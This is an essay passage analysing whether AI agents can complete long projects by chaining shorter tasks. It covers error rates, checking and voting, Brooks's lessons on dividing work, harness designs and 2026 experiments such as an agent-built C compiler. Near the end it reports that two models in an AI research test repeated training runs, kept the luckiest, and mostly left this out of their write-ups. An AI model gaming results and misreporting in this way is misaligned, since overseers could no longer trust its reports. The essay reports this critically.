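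Reasoning models could also do far more steps at once. Given a long list of words to add up, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% success, against 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. If errors were independent, 80% success over 2,176 steps would mean about one error per 10,000 steps. Those are 2025 models on a toy task, and Sinha and colleagues say doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. They also read annotated failures from three more realistic agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of those failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled the same spiral of repeated errors.

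Zhao found that making a task longer can also cause more errors in its early steps. In the test, each step multiplies the previous result by one number from a list and adds a number from another list. The open model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 such problems in two versions, one with 24 steps and one with 24 more added at the end, and ran each version of each problem eight times. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but got the same 24 steps right in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Most of the loss came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. With a second model, gpt-oss-20b, and problems of 48 and 96 steps, the gap was 32 percentage points.

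When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new problem, its error rate returned to about what it had been on the short version. This is some of the best evidence that chaining can do better than one long run, because the model starts each task without the clutter of a long one or the record of its earlier mistakes. But Zhao supplied the correct halfway value, and in a real chain somebody has to make sure that each result is correct before it is passed on.

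### Checking and trying again

In the earlier example of fifty links, each with a 50% chance of success, a perfect check after every attempt would let the system retry any link it got wrong. If it can make up to seven independent attempts per link, a link fails only when all seven attempts do, which happens once in 128 cases. The chance of completing all fifty links then rises from one in 10^15 to 68%, or to 95% with ten attempts. The average link needs about two attempts, so the whole project takes only about twice as much computing as a single pass.

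Now suppose the check lets through one wrong result in ten. Each attempt has a 50% chance of being right and accepted, and a 5% chance of being wrong and accepted, so about one accepted link in eleven is faulty. Under 1% of chains have no faulty links, and a typical chain has four or five hidden faults. Allowing more attempts doesn't help, because the system stops at the first result the check accepts. For half of all chains to be sound, the check would have to catch at least about 98.6% of wrong results, which is the same reliability the worker would need on each link without a check.

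Fewer faulty links get past the same imperfect check when the system makes fewer errors. If the system completed 80% of links at the first attempt, about one in 41 accepted links would be faulty, and 29% of chains would be sound.

A model may not be reliable at checking its own work. *SelfCheck* (2023), an early attempt to have language models verify their own reasoning step by step, noted that a model is likely to make the same errors in checking as it made originally. It therefore had the model redo each step without seeing the original, then compare the two. Later work surveyed by Chen and colleagues also suggests that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it unless they have outside evidence, such as the result of running a program. Software projects can get this evidence by running and testing the code, but a test suite that misses one wrong result in ten would still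 be too weak for this chain.

### Links that always fail

It is generous to assume that a model's attempts at a task are independent. METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed another third. This pattern is common in METR's data. An analysis by Nguyen and Fithian, cited by Zhao, found that a model's attempts at a task all succeed or all fail in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent.

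If week-long links follow GPT-5's pattern, the system will never complete about 17 of the fifty. Even with a perfect check and unlimited attempts, it can finish a project only if the project contains no such link, and the chance of that is (2/3)^50, or less than two in a billion. This probably overstates the problem a little, because METR runs each task only a handful of times. A task with a true success rate of 10% will fail six times in a row about half the time, but the system would probably complete it within a few dozen attempts.

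The calculation also assumes that hard links are scattered at random across projects. If they cluster, so that some projects are full of them and others have none, the average project is much more likely to be finished. In the extreme case where all the links in a project are alike, a third of projects would be impossible, and the system would finish the other two thirds given enough attempts. Correlation therefore makes retries less useful when attempts at the same link tend to fail together, but it makes long chains more likely to succeed when links in the same project tend to succeed together.

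A person can also take over the tasks the system fails, or split them into smaller ones. A company that supplies 17 weeks of human work for a 50-week project still saves most of the labour. But it doesn't have an AI that can do year-long projects, and it relies on the check to show which 17 weeks need a person.

### Projects that survive a faulty link

In all of these figures, a chain fails if any link is faulty. That is right for a mathematical proof, where one false step can invalidate everything after it, but developers routinely ship software with known faults. With the leaky check and seven attempts per link, about one link in eleven is faulty. If the project can tolerate up to five faulty links out of fifty, its chance of success rises from under 1% to about two thirds.

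Later repair helps almost as much. Suppose the finished project must have no faults, but work on later links exposes nine in ten of the faults that slipped through, and the system fixes those. About 62% of chains then end without faults. This calculation assumes that repairs take no work, which is reasonable for a misspelt label but badly wrong for a database design that thirty later links rely on. It also leaves out anything lost in the handover from one link to the next.

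A project's tolerance for errors therefore matters as much as the agent's ability, and time horizons don't measure it. METR notes that some work, where errors have serious consequences and are hard to spot, needs success rates of 98% or more before automating it is worthwhile. It also expects failures to get harder to repair as models improve. A model that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix.

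### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) shows that a system built on a language model can complete a very long chain of steps without a mistake. The system, MAKER, solved a 20-disk version of the Towers of Hanoi, a children's puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. In earlier tests, language models working alone had failed beyond five or six disks, which is a few dozen moves. MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model that was not among the strongest even at the time.

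MAKER gives every move to a new agent, which sees only the rules, the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. Several agents answer the same question independently, and the system accepts an answer once it has three votes more than any other. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to a single rival answer, the accepted answer is right with probability

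1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

where k is the required lead. The model's error rate was on the order of one in a thousand. At that rate, a single pass through the puzzle would contain about a thousand errors. With a lead of three, the chance of a wrong move falls to about one in a billion, and the chance of a flawless run is 99.9%. The lead needed to keep a given level of reliability grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a puzzle a thousand times longer would not need a thousand times as many votes per move.

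The formula assumes that errors are independent, and they mostly were. In two passes over the same 10,000 sampled moves, the model never got the same move wrong twice. A few moves were unusually error-prone for no apparent reason, including one that took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced such cases by discarding any answer that was very long or badly formatted, because such answers tended to come with confused reasoning.

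Week-long tasks offer almost none of these advantages. Voting amplifies a majority, so if p is one half, the formula gives one half however large the lead. Voting also requires matching answers. Two agents asked for the next move in the puzzle will give the same answer if both are right, but two agents asked for a week's worth of software will write different programs even if both programs work. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost of voting grows exponentially with the number of steps each agent takes before a vote, because agents become less likely to agree on all of them.

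The puzzle is also about as easy to divide as a long task can be. The rules already divide it into moves, and every move is the same kind of problem. Even after a million moves, the next agent needs to know only the positions of the disks and the previous move. No later move can reveal that the strategy was a mistake. Meyerson and colleagues supplied that strategy themselves because they wanted to study carrying out a plan separately from devising one, and they acknowledge that a short computer program would also solve the puzzle. The task isn't trivially divisible by METR's rule, since each move depends on the one before, but it is much easier to divide than the debugging job, in which each repair changes what the next worker has to understand.

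Two papers from 2026 begin to show where this kind of error correction applies. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) gives a mathematical theory of agents that check one another's claims, and treats MAKER as a large-scale example of the structure it recommends. The theory doesn't cover agents that argue with each other in the usual way, because their messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes a system in which an agent combines several attempts at the same long task. The system's instructions warn this agent against relying on a majority. One attempt backed by a clear result from a tool counts for more than several that agree through reasoning alone.

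Meyerson and colleagues think the main open question for their method is whether some important problems can't be broken into small enough steps, or would take too much computing to break down. In preliminary experiments, they had agents propose ways to split a problem in two and vote on the proposals, with promising results on multiplying large numbers. Schoolchildren learn a standard way to split up multiplication, but a team starting a year-long software project has to decide how to divide the work before it knows what the pieces will involve.

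## Can a long project be divided among workers who never see the whole?

Suppose an AI agent has a week to add refunds to an online shop, as part of a year-long project that other agents have been working on for thirty weeks. The agent has seen none of their work, so whatever it needs to know has to be in its instructions or in the files.

An agent working on one part of a project needs to know the project's goal, because some shops want to pay refunds in cash and others in store credit. It also needs to know the interfaces, the exact form in which its part exchanges data with the rest. If the refund code sends amounts in pounds and the payment code reads them as pence, each can pass its own tests while customers get back a hundredth of what they paid. The agent also needs the reasons for past decisions. A two-second delay in the payment code may look unnecessary, but the bank may reject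 faster requests. And unless someone has recorded what failed, the agent may spend its week on an approach that another agent already abandoned.

A person working alone remembers most of what they need to know about the project, and people on a team ask each other. Mistakes in how the parts connect are especially easy to miss. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) tests for them by combining changes that coding agents wrote separately. The changes merge without text conflicts, and hidden tests then check whether the combined program still works.

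### Ten minutes each

In late 2018, the research organisation Ought ran an experiment in which each programmer worked on a problem for ten minutes, then passed the code and a shared page of notes to someone who had seen none of it. The problems came from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles that call for a short program. One is to count the ways of writing 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. A programmer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for each problem.

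The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, which would have been enough for one person to solve many of them. But they spread that time unevenly, and 15 of the chains had five players or fewer.

The longest chain had 41 players working ten minutes each, nearly seven hours in total, and still failed, probably because of a mistake in one line of code. To find it, a player had to understand both the problem and the program, and ten minutes was too short for that. One participant recalled turns spent entirely on reading about what others had tried. That participant made the most progress when the previous player had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which required no understanding of the full problem. Some players spent their turns tidying the notes for the next player.

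Ought concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person alone. It did not rigorously compare the two, and the players might have improved with practice.

Ten-minute turns are also a harsh test, because catching up takes a larger share of a short turn. If a project needs W days of useful work, each turn lasts L days and each new worker needs h days to catch up, the project takes W / (L − h) turns. For a project of 250 working days, or about a year, split into five-day turns, one day of catching up raises the number of turns from 50 to 63. Three days raises it to 125, and with five days the project never finishes. Agents read much faster than people, but on METR's scale the reading still counts towards the length of the task. Catching up probably also takes longer as the project grows, since there is more to read.

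### One design, many hands

Software managers ran into the problems of dividing work in the 1960s. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, described them in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). The title refers to the habit of measuring work in months of one person's time, as if twelve people could do in a month what one person does in a year.

Brooks wrote that picking cotton can be divided among many workers because the pickers don't need to communicate. In programming, somebody has to teach each new worker the technology, the goals and the plan, so the work of training grows in proportion to the number of workers. If every part also has to fit with every other part, n workers form n(n − 1)/2 pairs that must coordinate. Four workers make six pairs, and fifty make 1,225.

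In Brooks's example, a project that three people should finish in four months falls a month behind, so the manager adds two people. An experienced colleague spends a month training them, and the team has to divide the work again, into five parts. The project ends up as late as it would have been without them. AI agents avoid much of this training, because a model already has knowledge of the technology and can read a plan in minutes, but the parts they produce still have to fit together.

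Brooks proposed having a few people design the system and everyone else build to their design. He adopted Harlan Mills's proposal for teams of ten, in which one chief programmer designs and writes the team's part with support from the other nine. A project of 200 people then has to coordinate 20 designers instead of 200 people, which reduces the number of pairs from 19,900 to 190. Above them, an architect designs the system as a whole.

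Brooks had learned this from a mistake on OS/360. The manager of its ten architects told him they could write the specifications in ten months, three more than the schedule allowed. Another manager offered to have 150 programmers do it on time, and Brooks accepted. The specifications came three months late and were of much lower quality. Brooks estimated that the lack of a unified design added a year to debugging.

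This is one manager's recollection, so we can't tell from it how common the problem is. It also supports only half of the case for chaining. Brooks's programmers could build their parts without designing the whole, much as workers in a chain would, but the architects had to understand the whole, and their work would have taken ten people most of a year.

### Two months to divide up six

Cotra's reservation about chaining concerns this design work. She suggests that dividing a six-month project precisely enough for people with no sense of the whole to carry it out might itself take two months. Her figure is only an illustration, but it matches Brooks's rule of thumb for software schedules, which allows a third of the time for planning, a sixth for writing code and half for testing. By that rule, a year-long project includes four months of planning, two of coding and six of testing, the last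 three of them spent on the assembled system.

The reservation matters little if planning can also be divided. Suppose that dividing any piece of work takes a third as long as the work itself. A 50-week project then needs about 17 weeks of planning. Dividing that planning takes about six weeks, dividing those six takes about two, and dividing those two takes less than one, which is short enough for a system that can do week-long tasks. The planning adds about 25 weeks in total, which increases the total work by half, but no agent does a task longer than a week.

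But Brooks thought planning should come from one mind or very few. If a single agent has to do all 17 weeks of it, the agent needs a horizon of 17 weeks. More generally, it needs a horizon a third as long as the project. At the reported pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, AI systems would reach that horizon a little under six months before they could do the whole project without chaining. Year-long projects would be about 15 months away instead of 20.

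So the reservation doesn't defeat the argument for chaining, but it could remove most of the benefit. Chaining would help much more if planning took a smaller share of larger projects. If planning time stopped growing, there would be something like the threshold T. A person could also do the planning, but then the AI wouldn't be doing the project unaided.

Cotra's two months would be spent getting the division of the project right from the start. A manager that plans one piece at a time, and checks each result before planning the next, can work from a rougher division.

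### How a harness chains the work

*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that works this way. Its manager, worker and auditor can all be copies of the same model.

1. The manager turns the user's request into a written list of requirements, all marked as pending. It has no access to the computer on which the work happens, so it relies on the written record.
2. It chooses an unmet requirement and writes a contract with the goal, the conditions for success, the limits on what the worker may do and the earlier findings that matter.
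3. A new worker reads the request, the record and the contract, and has up to 30 minutes to do the job. The harness keeps the worker's short report and discards the rest of its history.
4. The auditor, which never sees that history, inspects the files or the screen for itself. It may not change anything.
5. The manager updates the record from the audit, whatever the worker claimed, and returns to step 2. The cycle can run up to 25 times.

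Ma and colleagues ran Qwen 3.7-Plus, a model from Alibaba, in both the harness and Anthropic's Claude Code. On WeaveBench, a set of 114 tasks that combine desktop programs with the command line, the share of tasks completed rose from 52% in Claude Code to 81% in the harness. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which uses only the command line, it rose from 70% to 77%. On OSWorld 2.0, where the typical task takes a person about 1.6 hours, it rose only from 3% to 8%, and the two runs also differed in how the model could operate the computer.

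One WeaveBench task shows the value of recording failures. A dialog box in a network-analysis program stopped responding. Without the harness, Qwen noticed the problem but kept returning to the dialog box for more than 400 steps. With the harness, the record listed the failed attempt and the evidence still missing, and later workers looked for that evidence. The harness helped less on some short analytical problems, and on a few kinds it made results worse. An auditor can reject a wrong answer, but that doesn't help if the model can't find the right one.

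Checking was the main source of added processing. It made up 19% to 38% of the text that the models processed, compared with 2% to 8% for management. The harness used 2.3 times as much text as the plain run on WeaveBench but 24% less on Terminal-Bench.

This harness completes one piece at a time in a shared workspace, so it has no separate merging step. *OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that does have one, built for everyday requests such as researching a topic and turning the results into a slide deck. A planner divides the request into at most six subtasks, and each passes on only its answer and its files. A later stage combines these into one product, and a checker compares it with the original request, because the product can be missing something even when every subtask succeeds. If the checker finds a fault, the harness repairs that part.

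Zheng and colleagues also switched the stages off to measure each one's contribution. On 104 tasks with the model GLM-5.2, an undivided and unchecked run scored 77.1 out of 100. Dividing the work raised the score to 80.4, and so did checking an undivided run. Doing both raised it to 82.1 but nearly doubled the time, from 28 minutes to 54. These tasks are short enough for an agent to attempt in one go, so the results provide little evidence about projects that are too long for that.

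*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes a much longer project, in which a harness at Salesforce worked for ten days to reproduce a published result about training AI models. Its managing agent woke 211 times and read the state of the project from files each time. The agent lost its working memory 47 times and always resumed from the files. It also started 438 worker sessions, each with a written brief.

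A brief at the start was not always enough. Three worker sessions failed to work out why each training step took 958 seconds. The manager then wrote down six possible causes and gave another worker new directions every half hour, and the time per step fell to 180 seconds. If workers can get further guidance, their initial instructions can be less complete, but the manager has to keep following their work.

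The Salesforce agent also referred 25 matters to a person, who checked in once a day. This was a single project, and its goal was known to be achievable because other researchers had already published the result.

### Where long runs go wrong

Giving the whole job to one agent avoids handoffs, but agents lose track of long jobs. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called HORIZON to find out when this happens. For the web and operating-system tests, they chose tasks that GPT-5-mini had always completed, then inserted extra steps or joined several tasks into one. They also made tests with databases and simulated robot arms. In total, they collected more than 3,100 runs from GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet.

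Success rates held up fairly well when tasks got slightly longer, then dropped sharply, soonest on the web tasks. On the robot-arm tasks, GPT-5-mini fell from 93% on the shortest tasks to 41%, 26% and then 7% as they got longer, and Claude 4 Sonnet fell from 96% to 4%. Independent errors would not cause such a steep fall, since even a chain of ten independent tasks, each with a 93% chance of success, would succeed nearly half the time. But the robot test was unusually strict, because the model had to write its whole plan in advance and could not react to what happened.

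An AI judge sorted the failures into seven types, and in a trial on 40 runs it agreed closely with a human annotator. Four types arose as the work went on and made up 72.5% of failures: misunderstanding the instructions, missing a change in the environment, planning badly and building on an earlier mistake. The other 27.5% were false assumptions, lost information and forgotten constraints. An agent may forget a constraint that is still in the text it is given. For example, a user says never to touch the payment tables, and the agent later proposes deleting part of those tables' index.

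Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that stronger models alone are unlikely to fix this. Their evidence is thin because they tested only two models, both from 2025.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues traced the causes of 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. Half of the errors occurred within the first 18% of the run. The most common cause, in 40 runs, was a wrong decision by an agent that had enough information. In another 25, an agent made something up, such as the result of a search it had never done. In ten runs, all from the same system, the managing agent gave its workers a garbled version of the task or a different task altogether.

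In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs. Agents usually responded by changing their next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it, and no response fully removed the error.

That last finding sounds worse than it is, because the study included only failed runs and so left out any in which agents caught a mistake and went on to succeed. The runs were also short, typically about 9 steps in one of the two main systems and 33 in the other, and an AI model annotated them without a human check.

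Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that an independent checker could have caught the error in 74% of the runs. Restarting the agent from just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so a restarted agent would have repeated it. Fresh workers can likewise avoid a predecessor's confusion, but they still inherit a bad plan.

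### Which work divides well

Programming work is easiest to divide when the parts depend on each other at only a few points. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) points out that a bug fix usually changes a few lines in one place, which leaves little to divide among agents. Building a whole program gives several agents plenty to do, but its parts depend on one another and somebody has to fit them together.

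The choice of where to cut can matter more than the number of workers. *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) compared four ways of having agents write the same programs. One of them, Co-Coder, keeps closely related code with the same agent. These are its average results for one program with 375 tests:

| Method | Tests passed | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working in sequence | 59 | 71 minutes | $1.80 |
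| Dividing the work by file | 47 | 36 minutes | $2.37 |
| Claude Code's agent teams | 16 | 6 minutes | $0.21 |
| Co-Coder | 75 | 28 minutes | $0.87 |

Dividing the work by file was faster than working in sequence, but it cost more and produced a worse program. Co-Coder was faster than working in sequence, cost less and produced a better program, though even that program failed most of the tests.

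Adding workers can also make the division of work worse. In an example from *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026), a smaller team of agents kept its parts separate and passed 92% of the tests. With eight agents, the manager began assigning overlapping work on the same files, which made conflicts more likely. In interviews for *ParallelPilot* (2026), 11 of 14 people who run several coding agents at once said they divided the work so that agents would not touch each other's output. One had found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the work in sequence would have.

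Projects inside AI companies may be unusually short and easy to divide. This is an outsider's guess, but a plausible one for the experiments. Salesforce's agent ran about forty experiments in ten days, each with a written hypothesis, a test for success and a rule for stopping early. A worker could run one without knowing much about the others. Deciding what to try next is harder to divide among workers, because it depends on all the results so far.

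Cotra's example of a mathematician stuck for a year on one conjecture is the clearest case of work that is hard to divide. Nobody could have written fifty weekly assignments at the start of that year, because nobody knew what steps the proof would need. Many agents could still try different ideas at once, and one might find a proof sooner than the mathematician would, but each would be working on the whole problem. Once one of them has an outline, the proof may divide easily into smaller results, each with an exact statement that another worker can prove without knowing where the idea came from.

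## What happens when AI agents take on projects of weeks or months?

The most direct test of chaining is to give AI agents a project that would take a person weeks or months. Companies and researchers ran several such tests in 2026. Agents did best where a program could check their work, as when they wrote a compiler, rebuilt existing programs and solved a famous problem in mathematics. They did badly on open-ended research, where the only feedback was a noisy score or a critical review.

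### A compiler in two weeks

Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 copies of the company's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the programming language C in early 2026. A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run. Carlini wanted this one to be good enough to build the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system.

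The agents had no manager. Each one claimed a task by writing a text file, worked on its own copy of the code, merged its changes with the other agents' and stopped. The harness then started a new agent, whose only information about the project came from the code and the progress notes Carlini had told the agents to keep. The agents ran nearly 2,000 of these sessions in two weeks, without internet access, at a cost of just under $20,000.

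The finished compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can build a working version of Linux for three processor families. It also compiles large programs such as the database PostgreSQL, and it passes 99% of the tests in most standard C compiler test suites.

Carlini doesn't estimate how long a person would have taken to write the compiler. Cotra estimates that projects like this one would take people working on their own many weeks or months. Sixteen agents running day and night for two weeks work at most 5,376 hours in total, so the average session lasted less than three hours. Sessions cost about $10 on average. If one person would have needed 2,000 hours to write the compiler, which is only a guess, the average session did about an hour of human work.

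The individual tasks in this project were therefore probably much shorter than a week. They were also well within the ability of Opus 4.6, which METR estimated could complete 80% of tasks that take a person 70 minutes. The compiler is good evidence that agents can chain hour-long tasks into a months-long project under the right conditions, but it provides little evidence about whether they can chain week-long tasks.

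Carlini created many of those conditions. Most of the human effort went into the tests, which Carlini thought had to be nearly perfect or the agents would solve the wrong problem. Carlini collected test suites, watched for mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks to stop agents from merging changes that broke working code.

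The agents needed more help to compile the Linux kernel. Earlier, they could each pick a different failure to fix from a suite of hundreds of separate tests, but the kernel was one giant test, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini got around this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established C compiler, and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to involve that selection, and further rounds could narrow it down. This let each agent work on a different bug. So a person divided up the hardest part of the project, using an existing compiler that could already compile the kernel.

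The agents' compiler still has serious gaps. One stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors relies on GCC, because the agents' compiler produces over 60 kilobytes of code for that stage and Linux allows only 32. The assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, are unreliable. Even with every optimisation on, the compiler produces less efficient code than GCC with every optimisation off. Carlini tried hard to get the agents to fix several of these faults but mostly failed, because repairs and new features often broke something else.

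Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler toolkit LLVM, reviewed the code. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that he was generally impressed but concluded that AI is automating implementation, which makes design and stewardship more important.

Other long coding projects also accumulate faults. Snorkel AI publishes a benchmark of how code deteriorates as agents work on it, with 196 checkpoints across 36 problems. One of the strongest runs, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 69% on core functions but met the strictest standard at only 16% of checkpoints.

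Carlini had also given the compiler project to earlier models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later, produced one that compiled Linux. METR's estimate of the time horizon roughly doubled between those two models. We would expect a jump like that from the arithmetic of chains, but this is only one project.

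### A browser that "kind of works"

A few weeks before Carlini's report, the coding company Cursor had run a bigger experiment to see how far agents could get with projects that take human teams months. Cursor's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes hundreds of agents working at once on a web browser. Planning agents created tasks and worker agents carried them out. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether the project was finished, as Willison (2026) explained in a blog post of the same title.

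The agents ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. They used trillions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process), hundreds of times as many as building the compiler took. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said the agents had worked without any human intervention and that the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*).

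That description seems fair, since Willison found that the browser displayed Google's homepage mostly correctly, but with badly styled buttons, a huge plus sign near one of them and a garbled name on the tab. Willison had predicted that somebody would build a browser mostly with AI by 2029, and was surprised to see it happen three years early. Willison had based the prediction on conformance suites, existing public tests of whether a browser follows web standards, and called them a "cheat code".

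The browser is weaker evidence than the compiler, because a judge agent's opinion is less reliable than a 99% pass rate. The other projects on Cursor's list, such as a copy of Excel with 1.6 million lines of code and a Windows 7 emulator with 1.2 million, are also weaker evidence, because line counts don't measure how well the software works. In a more practical project on the list, agents spent over three weeks moving Cursor's own product from one interface framework to another.

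### Rebuilding programs without the source code

Anthropic and Cursor chose their own projects, so neither result gives a success rate. MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI and METR, uses a fixed list of 25 existing programs, including file utilities, tools for biologists and interpreters for programming languages. An agent has to rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code, but it can read the documentation and run the original on any input. To succeed, its copy must give exactly the same output as the original on every one of hundreds or thousands of tests, about a third of which the agent never sees.

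One of the programs is gotree, a toolkit for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI estimates on its *MirrorCode* page that an engineer without AI would take between two and 17 weeks to rebuild it, though nobody has timed a person on the task. Claude Opus 4.7 did it in 14 hours for $251. The best AI versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which Epoch AI considers near-perfect although it falls short of the strict pass mark.

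Another attempt ran for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600. MirrorCode uses one agent rather than a team, and its harness summarizes the agent's history whenever it becomes too long for the model to read at once. An agent on the nineteenth day therefore works largely from files and summaries, much like a new worker taking over the project.

When the benchmark launched in June 2026, Opus 4.7 led with 56% of programs solved, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Every model failed on the most complex programs, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Epoch AI's current leaderboard covers the 15 medium and large programs in two programming languages, with three attempts of up to seven days each. Epoch AI says the benchmark is not fully solved.

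The models probably saw many of the original programs during training, since the code is public. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that agents rebuilt some programs that showed no sign of it and failed to rebuild others that showed signs of it. It concludes that memorisation may contribute to the results but doesn't dominate them.

A reader of Epoch AI's newsletter raised a different objection, that the programs are mostly collections of standard, separate functions, so the tasks break down into small pieces that suit language models. This is a good reason not to read the 56% as a measure of skill at designing software. It is less of a problem for the chaining argument, which only requires that long projects can be broken into pieces an AI can do. How widely that argument applies depends on how many real projects can be broken down as gotree can.

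### Ten thousand agents and one proof

Mathematics allows an even stricter check than a test suite. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. The equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the answer in 88 hours. They proved that the fluid's speed can become infinite when a smooth outside force acts on it, and a computer checked the proof.

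If all the agents ran the whole time, they worked 880,000 hours, or 440 working years. There is no human time to compare this with, because nobody had solved the problem.

The proof shows that a large number of agents can solve a problem like the one facing Cotra's stuck mathematician in days. It is less clear that they solved it by chaining short tasks. Ten thousand agents might have divided the proof into small results and proved them one by one, or most might have tried ideas that failed while a few found one that worked. Retrying on that scale makes sense only if a check can reliably identify the successful attempt.

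It is also unclear how much the agents' success depended on people. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people had already made the hardest decision, which approach to try, and the agents' achievement was carrying it out.

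### Is it a long horizon or a good relay?

In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research says he thinks results like these come from a kind of work on which AI can complete much longer tasks than its measured time horizon suggests. Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026, AI systems would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are fairly difficult but easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. Partly for this reason, Greenblatt roughly doubled the estimated probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to a little under 30%.

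When tasks are easy to check, a company can train a model by having it attempt them many times and rewarding the attempts that pass. An agent working on a real project can also run the check itself, find its mistakes and try again. Cotra wrote in early 2026 that agents already seemed to have a horizon of more than 100 hours on extremely well-specified software projects, at a time when METR's estimate for the best model was about 12 hours.

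A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post suggested that it isn't fair to compare agents that can use unlimited computing power with one person working alone. A better comparison, in the commenter's view, is a relay with an unlimited supply of people, each of whom works on the project for only T hours. The horizon is then the value of T at which the relay can finish the project. The commenter thought the horizon for Greenblatt's examples might be a few days or a week on this measure, rather than months or a year.

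The commenter's explanation was that these projects are easy to delegate to a giant team of competent people who are new to the project. For the longest projects, the commenter thought this mattered more than companies' ability to train on such tasks. If so, agents should do much worse on projects that are hard to delegate in this way.

Greenblatt agreed that the relay horizon could well be only a few days, but had assumed a computing budget of between 1% and 100% of the cost of the human work, not an unlimited one. Greenblatt also pointed out that a one-week horizon means much more on the relay measure than on METR's. On the relay measure, it would mean that an AI has a 50% chance of matching a team whose members each leave after a week, even if the team uses up to 100 times the usual amount of labour. An AI like that might speed up AI research a lot.

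A limit of 100 times is very generous, since a relay would reach it only if people spent 99% of their time catching up. If a relay can finish a project at all, it can almost always do so within that limit. No employer would pay people to work this way, but agents might be affordable at $10 a session.

If the reply is right, agents finish months of work because the work splits into pieces of a few days. That would leave part of the case for chaining intact, since chaining would already work for projects of that kind. But success on them wouldn't tell us much about projects that don't split this way.

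### A training method that two models could not match

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of a kind of project that is harder to hand out. Epoch AI asked agents to invent a new way of improving a language model after its main training. The method to beat was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the paper that introduced SDPO. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access.

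Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of it, but the method also made training much slower, and adjusting for this lowers the figure to 15%. Sol also seems to have copied the method from ones it already had access to. Owen (2026), in the full report of the same name, put Fable 5's gain at 2%, which is effectively zero. Fable 5 may have been at a disadvantage, because Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research.

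Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest ones. Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeats, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. Anyone using this work would have to check all of it, which removes much of the benefit of delegating it.

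Even models that knew the SDPO method did not match the original result. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, got the best score by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Fable 5.1 started to do the same but gave up after some discouraging experiments. In another test, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it also fell short of the original result. The idea was therefore difficult to carry out as well as to come up with.

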